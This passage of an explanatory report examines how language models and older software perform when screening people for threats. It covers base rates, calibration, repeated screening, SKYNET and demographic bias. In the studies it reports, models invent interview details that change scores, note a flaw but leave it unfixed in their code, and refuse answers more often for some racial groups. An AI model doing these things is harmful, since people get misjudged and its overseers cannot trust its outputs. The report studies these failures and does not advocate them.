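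Small changes to the request had large effects. An instruction not to discriminate could sharply reduce how many people a model predicted would reoffend. Adding a photo made the models more accurate, although the photos came from a face database and did not show the defendants. The researchers suspect that any image changes how the models answer. They also told the models in the photo tests to act as a judge, which may explain part of the effect. These were 2024 models, but results of this kind for any model apply only to the exact wording tested.

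Two later studies suggest that a language model can add to existing risk scores when it can read text that older tools ignored. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the standard data about defendants, which also predicted poorly. The model had only the facts that older tools already used. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used models to measure qualities of written exchanges among people in a low-security facility, and concluded that such measures can be a powerful predictor where other data are thin.

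Models also compare best with professionals when reading text. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on suicide risk. In one study, GPT-4 detected 62% of suicide plans and clinicians detected 53%, but a larger share of GPT-4's flags were wrong (its precision was 0.6, compared with 0.7 for clinicians). A review of 29 studies found that language models, including older and simpler ones, frequently outperformed mental health professionals at early detection.

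Models also wrongly flagged many people in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on interviews with 373 people, some of them at high risk of psychosis, and compared the results with researchers' ratings. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 93% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 42% of the others. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B identified everyone at risk but also flagged 95% of the people who were not. Of the people Llama 3.3 70B flagged, 79% were at risk, but that share would be much lower in a general population because most of the people in this sample were at risk.

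Two specialists examined the 15 cases in which the models' scores were furthest from the researchers'. In about half, the model had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom, such as feeling mistrustful after being badly treated. The specialists also checked a sample of Llama 3.3 70B's written summaries and found that 93% represented the interview fully, while 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the score. Typically, the model used a phrase from the scoring instructions to say that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life, though the person had not said so. A threat-assessment form that lists warning signs could cause the same error.

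Language models get mixed results when they make predictions about individuals from a few facts. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models used people's answers to some survey questions to predict their answers to others. The best language model, Qwen3.5, was right 52.1% of the time without any training examples. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%, and a conventional statistical model with about 960 examples scored 58.3%. On average, the language models were slightly ahead of the statistical model on questions about the competence of political parties and 12 points behind it on questions about relations across the Taiwan Strait.

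Human judgement and older software also make many errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of statistical tools in courts, reports that people sometimes predict as accurately as the tools and sometimes less accurately. In one study it covers, a pretrial risk score produced more false positives than judges did on their own. A fair test of a language model would therefore compare it with the people or software it is meant to replace, using the same files.

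### A rare category

Nearly half of the defendants in the Florida test reoffended, but real threats are much rarer. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) tested GPT-5 on a rarer category, though it graded texts, not people. GPT-5  judged 1,250 chatbot replies separately for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Human annotators had found harm in only 146 of the resulting 5,000 cases.

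GPT-5 caught 70 of the 146 and missed 76, a recall of 0.479. It also flagged 233 harmless cases, so more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong (a precision of 0.231). Its accuracy was 93.4%, below the 97.1% that a program flagging nothing would have scored. DeepSeek V3.1 had a higher precision of 0.388 but a lower recall of 0.322.

GPT-5 did far better on the prompts that users might have sent to the chatbots than on the replies, with a precision of 0.820 and a recall of 0.917. Annotators had marked 854 of the 5,000 decisions for the prompts as harmful. The false-positive rates were similar, though, at about 4% for the prompts and 5% for the replies. Precision was lower for the replies partly because harm was rarer there and partly because GPT-5 was worse at recognising it.

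Of the 233 false positives, 143 were harmless texts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a refusal to help with something violent or advice on where to find crisis support. Novak's post about "destroying" Ohio is the same kind of text. Most of the other false positives explained, analysed or condemned something harmful. Violence was the category with the most false positives, at 118. The annotators wrote the prompts for the study to cover different degrees of harm, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-5 would be wrong on ordinary conversations.

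### Whether a score of 82 means 82%

Novak's risk score of 82 looks like a probability. It is one only if, among all the people who get 82, about 82% turn out to be real threats. A model whose scores pass this test at every level is calibrated. In symbols, where Y = 1 means a real threat:

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

Researchers usually measure how far a model's scores are from the true rates with the expected calibration error. They group people with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the true share of threats in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 900 people a score of 5%, and 45 of them are threats, so the gap is zero. It gives another 100 people a score of 82%, but only 12 of them are threats, so the gap is 70 points. The calibration error is only 7 points, because 90% of the people are in the first group. When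 threats are rare, the calibration error can therefore be small even if the scores of the people who get flagged are badly wrong.

Calibration is also different from ranking. A model that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between people. A model can also rank people well but be poorly calibrated. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on American census data. The models read ten facts about a person and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000. The chat version of Google's Gemma 7B ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.84, but it predicted a high income for everyone, so only 37% of its answers were right.

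Most of the 17 language models ranked people better than a simple statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records, but a more advanced statistical model beat them all. The language models' probabilities were much worse than their rankings. Versions trained to follow instructions tended to give probabilities near 0 or 100% even when the facts left the outcome uncertain. The chat version of Llama 3 70B was overconfident by 22 points on average. Base models instead stayed too close to 50%.

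The wording of the question greatly affected calibration. When Cruz and colleagues took the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question, its calibration error was 24 points. When they asked it to state the probability as a number, the error fell to 5 points, but it ranked people slightly less accurately. At least one model was well calibrated on each of five prediction tasks, but which model varied by task. A police force could therefore infer little about a model's scores for violence from its good result on income.

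Newer models are still poorly calibrated. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and estimate how likely each rating was to be close to the human one. GPT-5-mini came closest to ranking the texts as humans did, but its calibration error was 47 points. When the researchers instead asked it repeatedly and used the agreement between its answers as the measure of confidence, the error rose to 65 points on a smaller sample, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

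Acting only on a model's most confident flags may not help an agency avoid mistakes. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label statements from the US central bank, then measured how strongly the bank's tone followed inflation. The figure was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only the labels with confidence above 90 lowered it to 0.026, even further from the human result.

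Developers can adjust a model's confidence scores afterwards if they have enough correctly labelled examples. With 1,000 examples for each task, several standard methods cut calibration errors from more than 40 points to about 3, but largely by moving every score towards the average. The adjusted scores were therefore little help in deciding which answers to trust.

Other results are more encouraging. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested how well language models guess voters' race from their names. Various models ranked people at least as well as the standard statistical tool, although in Florida GPT-4o was overconfident, with a calibration error of 16 points against the tool's 10. A simple classifier trained on a language model's labels had an error of 3 points. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often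 AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. They probably did so well because they were given the results of similar agents, whereas an official who gives a model one person's file seldom includes the outcomes for a few hundred similar people.

### When an intervention hides the outcome

Even a recorded outcome may not show what would have happened if nobody had acted. Suppose a child-protection hotline sends a social worker to a family in serious trouble, the help works, and nobody reports the family again. The records make the family look safe, so a program trained on them may rate similar families as not needing a visit. Police records have the same flaw if a visit from an officer calms someone who would otherwise have become violent.

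Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models account for past interventions when they write risk-prediction software. They judged the models' code and did not ask the models to assess anyone. One acceptable solution was to train the software only on cases where nobody had intervened. This works if the records include everything that affected both the decision to intervene and the outcome.

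Without a hint, six models tested in August 2026 never solved the problem for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, solved it in 23% of their answers on child welfare, 2% on healthcare and 78% on job training. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code, though most of those answers warned the user. A plain description of how interventions affect outcomes raised the newer models' success rate to more than 99%. The strongest models can therefore solve the problem when given this description, but an official who is unaware of the problem won't know to provide it.

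None of these studies asked a model to pick out terrorists or attackers, and few public tests are likely to. Attackers are so rare that a test might include only ten of them. If the model caught eight, its true recall could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Testers could add famous cases, but the model's training data may already describe those people, and files written after an attack contain details that nobody had noticed before it.

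Secrecy is another obstacle. Relins and Birks could not publish their logs even after removing names, and intelligence files are even more sensitive. An agency may also fear that publishing which threats its system misses would help people evade it. But the agency could still measure false positives by running the model on the files of several thousand ordinary people, since nearly every flag would be a mistake.

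## Why does a small error rate produce so many wrongly flagged people?

Suppose an agency runs such a test and finds that its model flags only 1% of ordinary people. It then screens 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. The model's recall is 99%, so it misses ten of the threats. No model in the studies above did this well on both measures.

The model correctly flags 990 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,999,000 harmless people, which is 999,990. Of the agency's 1,000,980 flags, 990 are right, a precision of about 0.1%. If the model flags Peter Novak, and the agency knows nothing else about him, the chance that he is a threat is roughly 1 in 1,000.

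The model is wrong about 1% of threats and 1% of harmless people. Because there are 100,000 times as many harmless people, it misses ten threats but wrongly flags a million harmless people.

The same calculation works for any numbers:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Recall × prevalence is the share of everyone screened whom the model flags correctly, and false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) is the share whom it flags wrongly. In the example, precision is 0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.0099999), or about 0.00099.

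The formula for precision does not include the number of people screened. An agency that screened a city of 100,000 people with one real threat would have the same precision of 0.1%, but only about 1,000 wrong flags. Most flags are wrong because threats are rare. Screening a large population brings the number of wrong flags to a million.

People easily mistake the false-positive rate, here 1%, for the share of flags that are wrong, here 99.9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson, a computer scientist, writes that the answer surprised him too.

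A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal, if recall stays at 99%:

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99,999 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 100 | 91% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the prevalence, for half of the flags to be correct. Better recall would barely help, because a model that caught all 1,000 threats would add only ten correct flags and still produce a million wrong ones.

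Axelsson came to the same conclusion about software for detecting computer break-ins. On a small network that produces a million log records a day, perhaps 20 of them come from intruders. Even software that caught every intruder would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms.

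None of the language models in the studies above had a false positive rate close to 1 in 100,000. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless chatbot replies, which is 5,000 times that rate, though its rate on ordinary people's files could be much lower. An agency can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for flagging someone, but it would then miss more of the real threats, so it could not expect to move down the table and keep a recall of 99%.

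### Screening the same people every month

An agency that monitors social media may check the same people repeatedly. Suppose it runs a check every month with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each month's errors are independent. A harmless person's chance of going five years without a flag is then 0.999^60, or about 94.2%. Among 100 million harmless people, about 5.8 million would be flagged at least once in that time, although each check wrongly flags only about 100,000.

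Errors can also be persistent, because a model that misreads something in a person's file may misread it again next month. In the extreme case, the model flags the same 100,000 harmless people every month and no others. The total is still about 6 million wrong flags over five years, but each of these people receives 60 of them, whereas independent errors would spread the flags over 5.8 million people, most of whom would receive one.

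Critics of an earlier American programme overlooked this distinction. In the early 2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing Total Information Awareness to find terrorists by searching records of everyday transactions. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned Congress that monthly checks on everyone in the country could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year, even with an error rate of 0.1%. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) pointed out that the committee had assumed each month's errors were largely independent. They thought this assumption was unlikely to hold and estimated that it could inflate the total as much as tenfold.

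Language models probably make both random and persistent errors. The changing labels on the police logs are random errors. Other errors persist because they come from what is in the file. Novak's volleyball post and his namesake's arrest will still be there next month, and a model that wrongly flags him because of them once will probably do so again. An agency can also make a random error persistent by storing the flag. If next month's file includes the line "previously flagged", the model may treat its own mistake as evidence.

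How much evidence a second flag adds depends on which kind of error is more common. If errors are independent, only one harmless person in a million would be flagged in both of two given months, so a second flag would be strong evidence. If errors are persistent, a second flag would add nothing. An official who sees 60 flags beside Novak's name might reasonably think the case against him is overwhelming, even though all 60 came from the model misreading the same joke.

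### Coincidences among a thousand facts

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that harmless people get much less protection than one would expect when an agency requires many suspicious facts about a person, instead of one, before flagging them.

Pollanen, a mathematician, imagines a system that checks each person for 1,000 attributes, such as having visited a particular place or made a particular kind of payment. A harmless person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

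If the agency named 15 attributes in advance and required all of them, a harmless person's chance of being flagged would be 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose them. With that many sets, some harmless people will match one, even though any particular set is almost impossible to match.

To find out how many, Pollanen starts from the average harmless person, who matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes. The number of matches then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events. The chance of 15 or more is:

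P(15 or more matches) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ʲ / j!, summing over j = 0 to 14, ≈ 0.000226

That is about 226 false alerts per million people, or about 22,600 in the population of 100 million. Even if the system also caught 990 of the 1,000 real threats, its precision would be about 4%.

Collecting more data can greatly increase the number of false alerts. Suppose the agency doubles the number of attributes to 2,000 but still flags anyone with 15 matches. The average harmless person would have ten matches, and false alerts would rise from 226 to about 83,000 per million people. Raising the threshold to 24 would cut false alerts to about 120 per million, but the agency would miss real threats with fewer than 24 matches.

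In Pollanen's analysis, precision eventually approaches 100% as the threshold rises, though the system catches fewer and fewer threats. He still claims that beyond a certain scale no threshold can prevent failure, because he counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. Few useful systems could avoid that in a city of a million, so his claim is too strong for most purposes.

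The figure of 226 depends partly on the assumption that matching one attribute doesn't make a person more likely to match another. But someone who lives next door to a suspicious address probably also parks, shops and uses a phone nearby, so one innocent circumstance can produce many matches. Pollanen illustrates this with census records of 30,162 Americans, treating 15 ordinary characteristics, such as self-employment and foreign birth, as suspicious. A threshold of six matches flagged 5.9% of people, while the Poisson formula predicted 3.7%. At a threshold of eight, the actual rate was slightly below the prediction, so correlated facts often add false alerts, but not always.

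Pollanen also assumes that one person's matches are independent of everyone else's. He writes that a shared event, such as a large gathering, would increase false alerts, which is true if the event gives each person more matches. If each person's chance of being flagged stayed the same, the average would still be 226 per million, but the flags would come in bunches. The basic model also gives everyone the same chance of matching, which is unrealistic if the authorities watch some groups more closely than others.

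A language model that searches a file for "anything suspicious" resembles the system that accepts any 15 matches. Nobody has specified in advance which facts would count, so the model can build a case from whatever the file contains. Novak's file includes chemicals, an arrest and a post about destroying Ohio. A longer file would contain more combinations of facts, and some would look alarming by coincidence. At Pollanen's rate, a search through the records of 200,000 students would flag about 45 harmless students.

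But language models do more than count matches. A model could discount the chemicals because Novak is a chemist, but it could also treat that job as making the arrest more worrying, or invent a match. Nobody knows how many patterns a model uses or how often each occurs by chance, so Pollanen's formula cannot predict its false-positive rate, and an agency would have to measure it. The agency could also reduce chance matches by asking a narrower question, such as who has claimed the same benefit at two addresses.

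### When low precision may be good enough

Defenders of screening accept that most flags will be wrong but say the flags can still be useful. Kim Taipale, the director of a research centre on technology and security policy, told a US Senate committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007) that agencies should use such results only to decide where to look next. Taipale argued that a flag should never count as proof of guilt or automatically bring serious consequences.

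In the example of 100 million people, the agency must check about 1,011 flags for each threat it finds. If an analyst spends an hour reading each file, finding one threat takes about seven months of one analyst's time. Many governments would spend that time to stop a mass murderer. Choosing files at random would take about 100,000 hours per threat, or more than 50 years for one analyst. Checking every flag would occupy more than 500 analysts for a year, but a large government could hire that many.

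The defence is much weaker if a check means a visit from an officer, because a million harmless people would then receive one. It also depends on whether a check can settle the question. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, which is about face recognition and image scanners, reports that the political scientist Vera Wilde expects mass screening to fail when what it looks for is rare, when checking the results is costly or risky, and when no scientific test can verify them. An analyst can check whose arrest is in Novak's file, but not whether he will ever attack anyone. The analyst may also simply agree with the model, in which case the check catches no errors.

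Taipale's argument does not cover a programme in which a flag leads directly to a revoked visa or a place on a watchlist. By his own principles, a flag alone cannot justify either action.

Jensen and colleagues give a more technical reply to a *Scientific American* editorial, which imagined 1,000 terrorists in the United States and a system with a 99% success rate, and concluded that 2.8 million innocent people would be accused. The editorial assumed the software would classify each person separately, only once, and with a yes-or-no answer. Jensen and colleagues expected a realistic system to rank people, use the connections between them and work in several stages.

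If an agency ranks people by score, it can flag only as many as it can check. Suppose it can check 10,000 and starts with the highest scores. If those 10,000 include 300 of the 1,000 threats, 3% of the checks find a threat, which is 30 times the precision of the original list. About 990,000 harmless people avoid a check. But the agency doesn't check the other 700 threats, and the method works only if the model ranks people well at the very top of the list.

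Connections between people can narrow the population before the model reads anything. Taipale's example is a shared frequent-flyer number, which may mean little in itself but deserves investigation if the other person is a known terrorist. Suppose such links reduce the 100 million people to 100,000, including 500 of the 1,000 threats. Prevalence rises from 0.001% to 0.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model produces 495 correct flags and 995 wrong ones, a precision of 33%. The agency cannot find the other 500 threats this way, but it avoids nearly a million wrong flags.

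The links must be related to being a threat, because a random group of 100,000 people would contain one threat on average, and precision would still be 0.1%.

Narrowing can also raise the false-positive rate. The 1% rate was measured on ordinary people, but the people who remain after narrowing are connected to known suspects, such as cousins, landlords and journalists. The model will wrongly flag a larger share of them, perhaps for the same reasons that put them in the group. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, it produces 19,900 wrong flags and its precision falls from 33% to 2.4%. An agency that narrows its search therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate again on people like those who remain.

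Jensen and colleagues built a simple simulation and found that combining ranking, connections and repeated stages could greatly improve accuracy. They describe the model as illustrative, so although it shows that such a design can work, it doesn't measure how well any real system performs.

The same reasoning applies to current uses of language models. ICE's tip-processing tool reads reports about people, and real cases may be more common among those who have been reported than in the general population. A system that reads every visa holder's posts isn't limited to people someone has reported, so even with the same error rates, a larger share of its flags would probably be wrong.

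Taipale also argues that low precision can still be far better than chance. In the 100-million example, a precision of 0.1% is 99 times the prevalence, a ratio analysts call "lift". Taipale describes a shop that doubles its response rate from 2.5% to 5% by advertising only to the half of the population likely to be interested. The other 95% of recipients lose nothing by throwing the advertisement away. He argues that any appreciable lift helps a counterterrorism agency use its limited resources better.

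That is true if the agency would otherwise choose people at random, but investigators usually have better leads. Suppose one in 200 tips from the public leads to a real threat. Investigators would then find five times as many threats in an hour spent on tips as in an hour spent on the model's flags, despite the flags' 99-fold lift. The flags might still be worth checking if they led to people nobody would report.

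### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile-phone records in a programme called SKYNET. The software compared calling and travel patterns and was not a language model. Its false-positive rates became public when The Intercept published *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked NSA slides from June 2012.

The NSA had seven phones it associated with known couriers and wanted to find others like them among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. To test its software, analysts held back each of the seven in turn, trained the software on the other six and compared that phone's score with the scores of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the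 word "courier" reduced this to 0.008%.

Critics multiplied these rates by the number of phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that a 0.18% error rate across 55 million phones could mean about 99,000 mislabelled people. The lower rate would still give 4,400. If there were 100 couriers, and the software caught 50 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 other people, its precision would be about 1%.

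The multiplication is correct, but the slides do not show that the NSA ever flagged everyone above that threshold. The analysts fixed the catch rate at half of the couriers so that they could compare versions of the software. When they ran it on all 55 million phones, they looked at the highest scores. Of the top 100 phones, six were already "tasked", meaning selected by the agency for surveillance. That was about 46 times the average of 0.13 expected from random selection. The analysts thought this showed they were "on the right track" but called the results preliminary.

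It is also unclear what the NSA did with the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* summarises a dispute between the data scientist Patrick Ball, who strongly criticised the method, and the *Guardian* writer Martin Robbins, who questioned whether and how the agency used it to choose drone strike targets. According to the article, it is much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources that human analysts and commanders used. A second set of slides partly supports this. The American Civil Liberties Union's summary, *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" as a separate process from the automated analysis. So 99,000 is the number of phones that one version would have flagged at one threshold, and there is no evidence that the NSA treated all their owners as terrorists.

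The 46-fold lift is also weaker evidence than it appears. A tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier, and the other 94 phones in the top 100 could have belonged to harmless people or to couriers the NSA had not yet found. So the software's precision could have been very low or very high.

One of the phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It had the highest score of any phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, he has "absolutely" denied being a member. Nextgov notes that he often travelled to conflict areas to report, which could easily make his phone records look like a courier's. If the NSA was already targeting his phone for surveillance, it would have counted flagging him as a success in its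 test.

The false-positive rate of 0.008% comes from about eight phones out of 100,000, and the recall of 50% comes from seven couriers. Catching or missing one more courier would have changed recall by 14 percentage points.

The slides also contain evidence that narrowing the population can make software less accurate. In the first experiments, a simpler version of the detector had an error rate of 10% to 20% for both couriers and other people. It performed "much worse" when analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left the region. The couriers' travel probably stood out less among people who lived in the same places and used the same roads.

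## Are some groups wrongly flagged more often than others?

A false-positive rate is an average over all harmless people. A rate of 1% could mean that a model wrongly flags 5% of a minority that makes up a ninth of the population and 0.5% of everyone else. Tests of language models find differences between groups, though not always in the direction stereotypes suggest. Some differences would remain even if the model had no prejudice.

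### Ambiguous emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked how urgently the police should respond (*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, 2026).

The researchers wrote 15 calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In five pairs, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not mention religion. Five pairs tested race in the same way, using the words "Black man", and five tested gender by swapping a woman for a man. A professional interpreter wrote Mandarin versions with Chinese place names. Each model classified each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 answers.

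The models chose from five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). For each model, call and language, the researchers calculated how far the average level moved when a detail such as race or gender changed, and averaged these shifts, ignoring their direction. When a call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the average shift was 0.015 of a level. When the threat was ambiguous, such as a man leaving a backpack in a subway station, it was 0.207. Religious appearance had the largest effect, at 0.193, followed by gender at 0.117 and race at 0.082.

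A shift of 0.2 can mean that one answer in five moves by a whole level. The 34 largest shifts, each at least half a level, all came from ambiguous calls. DeepSeek V3.2's average shift was eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick.

Ambiguity probably matters because a small influence can change only a close decision. Suppose a model in effect scores each call and sends officers at once if the score is above 70. A detail that adds four points would bring police to an abandoned backpack that scores 68, but it wouldn't change the response to a stabbing that scores 95. The instructions also assign violence in progress to level 4, but they don't specify how urgent a backpack is, so for the backpack the model has to rely on whatever it associates with the people in the call.

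Most files that an agency screens are ambiguous, more like the backpack case than the stabbing. Peter Novak's file doesn't settle whether he is dangerous, so his nationality could affect the model's answer.

The details sometimes reduced suspicion. Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the priority of the abandoned backpack by 0.385 of a level in English, but lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. A few models caused most of that drop, with Claude lowering the priority by 1.667 levels. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220. Safety training may have overcorrected the models, though Guey and colleagues could not test this. Lowering the priority can also do harm, because the caller may be in danger.

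The audit had no correct answers to compare with, so it could measure how much a detail such as gender or race changed a model's judgement, but not how often the model was wrong. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the average effect of race was about half as large. ICE's tip-processing tool summarises tips in any language, so a test in English alone could miss some of its bias.

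### Dialect

A model's labels can also depend on how a person writes. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models labeled the dialect versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 labeled them toxic more often, by 9 points. A system that treats anger as a warning sign would therefore tend to flag speakers of the dialect more often for saying the same things.

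Names had much weaker effects. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but by only about one percentage point on average. In hiring decisions, every model slightly favoured Black names but was less willing to hire people who wrote in the dialect, by 31 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An agency that tested its model only by swapping names could miss the larger bias against dialect.

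In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the text mentioned race, but judged speakers of African American English negatively when it did not. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 study of emotion classifiers, found a similar problem in specialised software. One classifier's false-positive rate was 25% on texts with little African American English and 60% on texts with a lot of it.

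Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested how well four models identify hate speech in a standard set of sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But the set includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, for only some groups. These slurs accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people. Most of the differences in false positives disappeared when the comparison was limited to sentences that were identical except for the group named. The word "Black" therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, but a model could still wrongly flag someone who uses a reclaimed slur with friends.

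Differences in missed hate speech remained. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It tended to explain the sentences about women as dislike of an individual. A system with this fault could overlook threats against women while appearing accurate overall.

### Second-language writing

The best-known evidence about second-language writers comes from software that tries to detect AI-written text, which schools use to look for cheating. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students and by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans', according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model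 Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that asking ChatGPT to make the Chinese students' vocabulary sound more native greatly reduced the false positives.

Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. Second-language writers often have smaller vocabularies, which makes their text more predictable, but their grammatical errors make it less predictable. Vocabulary had the larger effect in the English essays, whereas Al Ali and colleagues found that errors had the larger effect in Czech, which has more complicated word endings. In their Czech tests, three kinds of detector showed no systematic bias against non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied to the 2023 study that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only for texts under 300 words.

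The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to any particular detector today. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT existed. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. The study had no native writers for comparison, but it shows that whether a student is accused can depend almost entirely on which detector the school uses.

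Language models also judge second-language writing in tasks other than detecting AI-written text. Six models rated non-native Japanese lower than native Japanese in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), though by a smaller margin than Japanese readers did. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a model's errors in scoring essays by non-native English speakers increased when it correctly recognised the writers as non-native.

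### Uneven refusals

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes, but it may decline more often for some groups than for others. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) asked models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with the voters' self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. In these cases it refused, answered "Unknown" or chose a category the study did not score.

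Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity, a conventional tool, was right about 90.0% of the voters whom both tools labelled. Across all voters, pyethnicity scored only 78.5%, because that figure includes harder names that Haiku did not label.

The missing labels distorted other results. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. The gap calculated from Haiku's labels was 10.3 years, partly because Haiku had answered "Unknown" for many older Black voters. When the researchers filled the gaps with pyethnicity's labels, the age difference was almost exactly right. The combined labels still understated the difference in Democratic registration by half, because many of the labels were wrong.

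An agency that has no record of people's race may use a language model to infer it from names, so that it can check whether it flags some racial groups more often than others. If the model refuses more often for some groups' names, the results could hide a disparity or suggest one that doesn't exist. A threat-screening model could also refuse more often on one group's files, and those people would then face whatever the agency does with unanswered cases, such as a manual investigation.

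Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Haq and Saldías found that two smaller models refused more requests when the user said he was Black.

### More records, more accidental matches

A system can apply the same rule to everyone and still wrongly flag one group far more often. Pollanen showed that when an agency checks someone against many suspicious facts, that person will match some by accident. People with more records have more chances to match.

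He imagines two neighbourhoods of 100,000 harmless people each and a system that checks 100 facts about each person and flags anyone who matches at least three. The authorities watch the second neighbourhood more closely, so its residents have a 2% chance of matching each fact, compared with 0.5% in the first. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, which is 23 times as many, although the chance of matching each fact is only four times as high.

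A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong flags but makes the disparity worse. If the system required five matches, it would wrongly flag about 17 people in the first neighbourhood and 5,300 in the second, a ratio of roughly 300 to one.

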